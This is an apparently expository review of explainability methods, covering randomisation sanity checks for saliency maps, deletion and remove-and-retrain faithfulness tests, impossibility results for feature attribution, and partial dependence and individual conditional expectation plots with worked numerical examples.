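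Maps from integrated gradients, and from the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input, seem to depend on the model's parameters under one comparison but not another. People can still see the object in a random network's maps. But the rank correlation with the trained network's maps falls to about zero as soon as the last layer is randomized, as Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found for integrated gradients in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*.

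The object stays visible because these methods multiply the gradients by the input, which leaves black pixels at 0. Multiplying random gradients by a handwritten 7 on a black background gives a speckled 7. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left out the multiplication, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps dropped by almost half. They saw the same effect in the label test on MNIST, where the maps kept the digit's shape with the multiplication and looked random without it.

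Discarding the sign also hides changes. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 5, −4, 0 and 0 before randomisation and −5, 4, 0 and 0 afterwards. The rank correlation is −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values. A map that shows only absolute values looks the same before and after, although the evidence for the class has become evidence against it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that two of the inventors of integrated gradients showed that their method passes the cascading test if the signs are kept.

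### Why modified backpropagation can ignore the class

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each ReLU. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that discarding these signals is enough to reproduce the input image in a simple random network.

For example, a patch with one bright pixel and one dark pixel can be written as (1, 0). A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies across the image, and its ReLU is on if the weighted sum of the patch is positive. Suppose four filters are on, two with weights (0.8, 0.6) and two with weights (0.8, −0.6), and within each pair one filter raises the "gazelle" score by as much as the other lowers it. The true gradient adds the filters with those signs, so they cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the two filters that lower the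 score and adds the other two, giving (1.6, 0), which is a brighter version of the original patch.

With many random filters, the same thing happens for any patch $y$:

$$\sum_{i:\; w_i\cdot y>0} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i \;\approx\; \text{constant}\times y$$

Here $w_i$ is a filter and $V_i$ is the weight that connects it to the class score. Random filters point in all directions, but every active filter points at least partly towards the patch $y$. In the sum, the components perpendicular to $y$ cancel and the component along $y$ remains. The class affects only the $V_i$, and about half of these are positive for any class, so "truck" gives the same picture as "gazelle". The true gradient includes both positive and negative $V_i$, so its sum is noise.

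The recovery works well because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a network needs at most on the order of a thousand 3-by-3-pixel colour filters to reproduce an image closely. A network whose units each connect to the whole image gave a worse picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

Training changes the map, but not in a way that helps explain why the network chose a class. First-layer filters in a trained network typically respond to edges, so flat patches drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded trained parameters into VGG-16, a standard image network, one layer after another. The map grew cleaner with each group of trained convolutional layers, but loading the parameters of the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. They also altered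 a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in methods that pass down only positive relevance, such as Deep Taylor Decomposition and a popular variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). At each layer, these methods multiply the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends 60 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 percent to the other. The table below tracks the relevance for two classes that start with all their relevance on different units.

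| | Relevance for "gazelle" | Relevance for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| At the top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| One layer down | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Two layers down | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| Three layers down | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the analyst's choice of class makes little difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector it multiplies into a multiple of the same vector. Because software rescales the map before displaying it, the last layer then has no visible effect. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed down shares of 1.5 and −0.5, for example, the results for the two classes would move further apart.

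Sixt and colleagues used 200 images, mainly with VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. For the affected methods, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, produced maps that changed as they should. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they blocked the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

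The basic LRP rule, which divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions, does not have this problem. In networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. So only some versions of LRP fail the randomisation test. A mixed version uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and one that gives more weight to positive contributions for the convolutional layers. Randomising the parameters of VGG-16 did change this version's maps, but it seemed to brighten or darken whole regions without altering the detail inside them.

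Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, traced both kinds of failure to one step. All these methods remove terms that point away from the layer's input, so what remains resembles the input more closely. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, not how much each pixel contributes to the score. This fits the experiments on VGG-16, where a guided backpropagation map seems to show what gets through the convolutional layers. An engineer might want to know that, but most users who ask "why gazelle?" want to know why the network chose that class, and two classes can share nearly all of that information.

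### From an unchanged map to a verdict

The case against a method that fails can be set out as an argument:

1. An explanation of what a network learned must change if someone destroys the learning.
2. Randomising the parameters destroys the learning.
3. A similarity score detects whether the map has changed.
4. The method's map did not change.
5. Therefore the method does not explain what the network learned.

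Critics of the test accept the general idea that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute whether each step holds in the experiments that researchers ran.

A saliency method should be able to give different maps for different models, but the map need not change for every image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit because nothing else is there, and a random network may respond to it for the same reason, so the correct map could be the same for both. ImageNet photographs, which typically show one centred object, may cause a milder form of the problem.

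Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture contained a digit and possibly an added rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99 percent accuracy. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. For the trained networks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object each time, while its maps for the random networks covered both objects. Guided backpropagation passed as clearly as the plain gradient did on these tasks.

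This result is probably compatible with that of Nie and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with a completely random one, so the convolutional layers differed too. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out in those layers, and guided backpropagation would show that. The finding that the map does not depend on the final layers concerns a different comparison. A user with one trained network who asks first "why cat?" and then "why dog?" will still get almost the same map twice. Sixt and colleagues argue that the same single-object images hide this fault, because people don't ask "why dog?" about a photograph that contains only a cat.

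**Does randomising destroy the learning?** Randomising every parameter does, but it leaves the network's design in place, and the design alone can produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3 by 3 block of positions centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter's weight for the step from $p$ to $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform area of sky, all the neighbouring ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Along the gazelle's back some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes there and the outline appears, even with random weights.

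The cascading test also uses only partly randomised networks for most of its steps. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, up to layer 12, and randomised the rest. LRP maps continued to mark faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and to leave grass and the surface of a lake blank. Binder and colleagues argue that this is correct, because if the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

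Random weights also tend to preserve the importance of strongly activated units. For example, consider two groups with the same number of units, where one group's activations are ten times as strong. If random weights make the stronger group increase the input to a unit in the next layer, a theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of increasing it by more. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a saliency map that barely changed in that case reflected how little the network had changed.

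These are good reasons not to require a completely different map. They do less to justify a map that stays identical when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized, because that layer determines which patterns count towards each class. Binder and colleagues give reasons to expect some structure to survive, but the failing methods kept nearly all of it.

**Does the score detect change?** It can also report change where there is nothing worth measuring. In a small window where two maps $A$ and $B$ have the same mean, the SSIM is

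$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance, $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance, which measures how far the two maps rise and fall together, and $c$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so their score is close to 0, the best possible result in the randomisation test. If a faithful map rightly keeps half its structure, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, it scores about 0.5 and looks worse. A program that ignored the classifier and coloured the pixels at random would beat it.

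Binder and colleagues think this explains part of the plain gradient's success, because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. They conclude that testers should use the score only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. Their smoothed test averages each method's maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of random speckle. Their more efficient test randomises the whole network once, rather than layer by layer, and replaces the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex, or disordered, the map becomes. Pure noise should not score well because it is as disordered before randomisation as afterwards.

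A guided backpropagation map depends on the network's lower layers but not its higher ones. It therefore does not explain how the network chose between classes. This conclusion is narrower than the one first published, which was that the map explains nothing the network learned.

### Text and transformers

The results for images may not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and then randomised its parameters from the top layer down. The integrated gradients maps changed almost immediately. The median cosine similarity between the old and new word attributions was close to zero, whether or not the method multiplied by the input. For images, maps multiplied by the input had kept their structure.

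This is probably because an analyst sums the attributions over the long list of numbers that represents each word, so positive and negative values cancel. The list also has no visible outline that could survive, unlike an image of a digit.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images, but their evidence is thin. They used ten random trials per layer and checked the averages on only ten inputs. They also compared image maps mainly with SSIM and text maps with cosine similarity. When they used rank correlation for both, the typical value was close to zero for both. The difference may therefore be mostly in how the maps look to a person, because after randomisation an image map can still look like an explanation of the photograph, while a text map colours arbitrary words.

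*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to show how much each image patch contributes to the prediction. Its maps changed substantially. Rank correlations between the original and randomised maps were low, and Pearson correlations were somewhat higher. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

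### What passing and failing establish

The test does not support that inference. A program that displayed a network's first few thousand parameters as coloured squares would get an excellent score, because every square would change, yet the squares would give no information about any photograph. Passing shows only that a map depends on the parameters in some way. HiT's maps may well be faithful, but evidence for that would have to come from its design or from tests that alter the image. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had already described the tests as potentially useful initial checks and not as an ultimate measure of quality.

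Failing these checks is more informative than passing them, provided that the tester knows which layers were randomised, kept the signs of the map's values and used images in which the right answer could differ. If randomising the final layer changes the prediction but not the map, the map is unsuitable for explaining why the network preferred one class to another or for finding faults in its final layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey of the field, reasonably still lists failure on these checks as the characteristic weakness of methods that modify backpropagation.

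A map that fails may still highlight pixels that matter. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the class score when blurred. The outline of the main object probably matters for most classes the network would consider, so a method can find it whichever class the network predicts. Sixt and colleagues give the example of positive-only LRP, which researchers have used to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Small local features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scan contains no second object to confuse with the first. The map's insensitivity to the final layers might do little harm there, but on a photograph of a cat and a dog it would leave the user unable to tell which animal the map was about.

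## Whether saliency maps mark the features that matter

A saliency map can highlight the wrong pixels even if it changes when the network's parameters change. Researchers usually test whether the highlighted pixels matter by altering them and checking how the prediction changes.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Elisha and colleagues run it as follows:

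1. Rank the pixels of an image by their attributions.
2. Turn the top 10 percent black and record the network's probability for the class.
3. Do the same for the top 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Suppose a network gives "gazelle" a probability of 0.9, and an analyst removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map's ranking, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the area is 0.24. With another's, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the area is 0.51. The first map better identifies pixels that the network responds to.

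An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Insertion and deletion tests can favour different maps. If either horn is enough for the network to recognise a gazelle, a map that marks only the left horn does well on insertion, because restoring that horn brings the probability back, but badly on deletion, because the network can still use the right horn.

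Both tests normally measure the probability of a single class, so they can't show whether a map explains why the model predicted one class rather than another, such as husky rather than shih-tzu. For these contrastive questions, Elisha and colleagues track the difference between the two classes' probabilities as they remove pixels.

A more serious objection is that a photograph full of blacked-out patches is unlike the images the network was trained on. The probability may fall because the image is strange, not because the missing pixels were important. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends when they used blur or noise instead of black, but those images are unfamiliar too.

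### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered photographs are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But when they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

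Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal. The experimenters compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on the result. The further the accuracy falls, the more useful the removed pixels were. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector. These are their results on ImageNet with 90 percent of the pixels removed:

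| Ranking used to choose the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 11.1% |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than any other method. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

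The sign of the attributions explains part of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as unimportant. Squaring the values of the three basic methods, without averaging, made them slightly better than random. That is still far from 11 percent, and they do not explain the rest of the gap. They noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

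Scattered holes are easier to fill in, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, was among the best methods. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. The paper gave smoothness as a possible explanation for Grad-CAM's result, and smoothing another method's maps brought that method up to the same level. Smoothing a map adds no information about the network, so at least some of Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from the shape of the holes.

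ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, and a faithful map highlights the watermark. If the experimenters remove it from every picture, a new network can learn what horses look like. Accuracy then barely falls, so the faithful map scores badly. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original and that redundant features can hide the removal of informative ones.

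The ROAR paper demonstrates the difference with invented data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the answer. It removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until it began removing the 4 informative features, which the paper counts as the right result because the ranking had put useless features first. But all 16 features also shared the same random noise, typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can cancel such noise by subtracting a feature that contains only noise from one that contains both noise and signal. The original model would therefore have relied on the "useless" features, and the drop without retraining was at least partly genuine. ROAR correctly showed that these features carried no information about the answer, but it missed that the original model used them.

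### Why attributions can fail to show local behaviour

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients does poorly on ROAR even though it satisfies mathematical requirements such as completeness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that completeness can't be relied on for working out how a model would respond to a small change in a feature, which is one of the most common uses of attributions.

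Their theorem applies to any method that has both linearity and completeness, whether completeness is measured from one baseline or from the average over many. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

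Consider two lenders who score applicants by the age of their accounts, $x$, in decades:

$$g(x) = x \qquad\qquad h(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Both give 0 to an applicant with no history and 1 to an applicant with ten years. With no history as the baseline, completeness means the attribution must be $1 - 0 = 1$ for both lenders. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +1 for $g$ and −2 for $h$, which peaks at 1.33 just before seven years and then declines. Another year of history would raise the ten-year applicant's score to 1.1 with the first lender and lower it to 0.77 with the second. The applicant could see which would happen from the gradient, but not from the attribution.

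The proof generalises this example. A model can combine any behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling, with any attribution. The attribution depends on the baseline, which is some distance away, so bending the model in between can produce any desired attribution without changing the behaviour near the input. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features. The proof needs a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to bend this way, such as reasonably large ReLU networks.

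For a user who sees only the attribution, the consequence is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model reacts to a watermark. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of flagging a model that does, and specificity is the worst-case probability of clearing a model that doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which a user could also achieve by flagging nine models in ten at random.

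Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. A zero attribution does not imply this, because a model's output at an input can equal its average output over the baseline and still change steeply near that input.

Training might never produce the awkward models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and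 integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while someone looking at a saliency map is usually interested in a whole region.

The theorem doesn't make integrated gradients wrong about the difference between an input and its baseline. It also leaves several ways to study local behaviour. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and most methods work on linear models. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. If the model's output can't change faster than $L$ times its input, the chance that $n$ random trials reveal a sensitive feature is at least

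$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change in the input and $\varepsilon$ is the change in output worth detecting. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a 92 percent chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, though. For ten pixels of a watermark that may matter only in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a user needs roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90 percent.

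*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when features carry nearly the same information. If a lender has two such features, one trained model may rely mostly on the first, and an equally accurate model may rely mostly on the second. A faithful ranking of the features must then differ between the two models. To keep the ranking the same, the analyst must either misdescribe one of the models or decline to say which feature matters more.

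### Shifting the inputs

Two networks that work identically can have different saliency maps. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. They adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift exactly. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions.

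Plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks, but maps of the gradient times the input differed. If every pixel had a gradient of 2, a white stroke would get 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and the black background would get 0. In the second network the stroke would get 0 and the background −2, so the map would highlight everything except the digit. Layer-wise relevance propagation was also sensitive to the shift. SmoothGrad's output changed whenever the maps it averaged did.

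Integrated gradients produced the same maps for both networks when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, but different maps when it was zero. Zero is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, so the maps should differ, though Kindermans and colleagues count this as a failure. Programmers routinely rescale images before classifying them, so a user who doesn't know what zero stands for could be misled. Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately manipulate maps without changing a model's predictions.

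### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

A doctor might judge a saliency map by whether it points to the disease. Radiologists have outlined findings such as an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a separate group of radiologists has marked the most representative point of each finding. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with these annotations for 520 findings. The second group's points fell inside the outlines 88.8 percent of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map did so 57.5 percent of the time for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1 percent for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

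The hit rate depended heavily on the type of finding. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.7 percent for all outlined findings. An enlarged heart is big and always in about the same place, so a map that pointed to the middle of the chest regardless of the network would also hit it often.

When a saliency map highlights something outside the area a radiologist outlined, the cause may be the network. The network might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, and the hospital would learn that the network fails on patients who haven't been treated yet. A hospital that discarded the map because it didn't match the radiologist's outline would miss this warning.

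But the network may be relying on the lung, and the map may be wrong. The overlap score would be the same whether the network relied on the tube or the map was wrong. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for its whole area, so it can colour a region that later layers ignore. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes this fault. Grad-CAM also produces a coarse grid, which makes small findings easy to miss. The gap between the two networks is ambiguous too, because the transformer may rely on different parts of the X-ray or Grad-CAM may suit it less well. To find out which part a network relies on, someone would have to alter the tube or the lung in the image and see which change affects the prediction.

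### Disagreement among methods and metrics

Guided backpropagation is an example of how much a saliency method's rating can depend on the test. It does badly when experimenters randomise a network's final layers. It does better than the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues blur the highlighted regions, but worse than the plain gradient in the ROAR results on ImageNet.

Faithfulness metrics often disagree with one another. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that read documents. One metric correlated with several others at around 0.5 to 0.65, but two metrics didn't correlate with any of the rest.

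Some of the disagreement arises because a metric can work in much the same way as the method it is used to evaluate. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of occlusion maps, which are made by covering regions of an image and measuring how much the model's score falls. One common metric does the same, so it aligns closely with occlusion maps. Metrics designed to avoid the weaknesses of this approach give noticeably different rankings. A researcher who picks a few similar metrics can therefore make a method look better than it is.

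A map can also score well because of a flaw in the metric. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. This could happen if a test keeps only the highlighted pixels and checks that the prediction stays the same, since a map that highlights almost the entire image will pass.

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison of saliency maps, because each evaluation has its own implicit assumptions. They also find that the maps give too little information about the network's accuracy, the relationships between classes and the effects of modifying an image. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation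 Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the right test depends on which claim about the model the explanation is meant to support. On that view, a good deletion-test result supports the claim that the network responds to the highlighted pixels, but doesn't support advice such as telling an applicant to wait another year.

A direct experiment is often better than any saliency map for testing a specific suspicion. An engineer who thinks that a classifier recognises horses by a watermark can paint over the watermark, paste it onto pictures of cars and run the classifier again. A map is more useful before she has a suspicion, but it may not lead her to one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that watermarks appeared in only about 20 percent of the horse pictures in one well-known training set, and that even when a model consistently uses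 such a shortcut, the explanation for a particular picture may not show it.

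## What partial dependence plots and individual curves show

A saliency map covers a single input, so an analyst who wants to know how a model treats a feature in general would need many maps. If the model has a modest number of meaningful features, as the loan model does, she can draw a partial dependence plot instead. Friedman (2001) introduced these plots in *Greedy function approximation*, together with gradient boosting, a way of building a model out of many small decision trees. The plots work for any model that turns a row of features into a number.

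### Computing the curve

To draw the plot for one feature, a program does the following:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as debt ratios of 20, 40 and 60 percent.
2. Set the feature to the first grid value in every row of the data, and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other grid values, and join the averages with a line.

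As a formula, the height of the curve is

$$\widehat{PD}(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\big(x_S,\, x_C^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\hat f$ is the trained model, $x_S$ is the value of the chosen feature and $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for all the other features of case $i$. This average over $n$ cases is an estimate. Partial dependence itself is the expected prediction over the whole population from which the cases came.

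Suppose a lender's model predicts the chance of repayment, in percent, from the debt ratio $d$ and the number of late payments $l$:

$$\hat f(d, l) = 100 - 0.2\,d\,(1 + l)$$

The lender has data on three applicants. Bold type marks each applicant's prediction at their actual debt ratio.

| | Late payments | Prediction at 20% debt | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0 | 96 | 92 | **88** |
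| Emil | 1 | **92** | 84 | 76 |
| Farah | 2 | 88 | **76** | 64 |
| Average | | 92 | 84 | 76 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence plot. Dora scores higher than Farah because Dora has no late payments. If the analyst had just plotted the three real predictions (92, 76 and 88) against the applicants' debt ratios, she might have concluded that the model predicts higher scores for a debt ratio of 60 percent than for one of 40. Friedman averages over all the applicants at each grid value to avoid this mistake. However, six of the nine predictions are then for applicants who don't exist, which can cause serious problems when features are strongly correlated.

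The method is slow for large data sets. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, notes that each grid value requires a full pass over the data, so 50 grid values and 10,000 applicants mean 500,000 predictions. The library has a shortcut for some tree-based models. Wherever a tree splits on a feature that isn't being plotted, the library follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

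The curve describes the model, and a different model of the same data can have a different curve. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which the features had curved and interacting effects, and fitted three models to it. The linear regression's plots were straight lines, as they always are. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, fitted some of the noise, and its curves were jagged. The support vector machine, which can fit smooth curves, came closest to the true effects and had low error on new data. Molnar and colleagues therefore advise checking a model on data it wasn't trained on before drawing conclusions about the world from its plots. Even then, the curve may not show what would happen if somebody changed the feature, as in the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma.

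### Plots of two features

A program can also set two features at once to every pair of grid values and show the average predictions as a heat map or contour map. Friedman did this with a model that predicts how much titanium a garnet contains from its other chemicals, using data on 13,317 garnets. When gallium was at its lowest, the amount of zirconium made very little difference to the prediction, and vice versa. As either one rose, the other mattered more, which two separate curves could not have shown.

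Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Two-feature plots show interactions well, but the analyst has to know which pair to plot, and ten features make 45 pairs. Plots of three or more features are hardly readable.

### What averaging hides

A one-feature plot can hide an interaction completely. Suppose a model multiplies two features, $\hat f = x_1 x_2$, and $x_2$ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half, whatever their value of $x_1$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is then

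$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-x_1) = 0$$

Raising $x_1$ by 1 changes every prediction by 1, but the plot is a flat line, so a reader would naturally think that the model ignores $x_1$.

Friedman knew that the average is a useful summary only if the feature's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other features. But he also wrote that the plot is a complete description whenever the model adds the feature's effect to the other features' effect or multiplies the two. The example above is an exception to the second case, because the average of $x_2$ is zero and multiplying by zero makes the curve flat. Even when the plot has the right shape, it can show the wrong size of effect for most people. The lender's curve falls by 16 points between 20 and 60 percent debt, which is correct for Emil, but Dora's prediction falls by 8 points and Farah's by 24.

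### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the curves without averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the model's predictions for one case as the chosen feature varies and the others stay as they are:

$$\hat f^{(i)}(x_S) = \hat f\big(x_S,\, x_C^{(i)}\big)$$

Each applicant's row in the loan table is an ICE curve, and the partial dependence plot is the average of all of them. For $\hat f = x_1 x_2$, the flat line splits into two, one with a slope of +1 and the other with a slope of −1. (Friedman had already suggested comparing the average with the curves of a few randomly chosen cases.)

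If the curves are parallel, the feature has the same effect on every case and the average loses nothing except the differences in height. Curves with different shapes reveal an interaction. These can be hard to see when the curves start at very different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred ICE curves. They pick a reference value $x^*$, usually the lowest or highest in the data, and subtract each curve's height at that point:

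$$\hat f^{(i)}_{\text{cent}}(x_S) = \hat f^{(i)}(x_S) - \hat f^{(i)}(x^*)$$

With 20 percent debt as the reference, all three applicants' curves start at 0 and fall to −8, −16 and −24. The centred plot makes the interaction obvious, but it no longer shows that Dora has the best score at every debt ratio.

Goldstein and colleagues tried this on data from a clinical trial, with a model that predicted how depressed 156 patients would be after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for the choice of treatment was flat, but the centred curves ranged from −3 to +3 points on the depression scale, a clinically important difference. When they coloured the curves by marital status, they saw that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. A doctor who saw only the flat plot would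 have thought that the model predicted no difference between the treatments for any patient.

### Too many curves

With thousands of cases, the curves in an ICE plot overlap so much that they can't be told apart. The scikit-explain guide *Individual Conditional Expectations (ICE)* puts the limit of readability at about 200 curves. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the curves for their larger data sets. *SpICE* (2023) criticises one software package for always showing only ten curves. It suggests using transparent lines and a stratified sample, which takes some curves from each part of the data. A random sample can miss a small group. If 2 percent of applicants respond differently to debt, a random sample of 50 curves will include none of them about 36 percent of the time.

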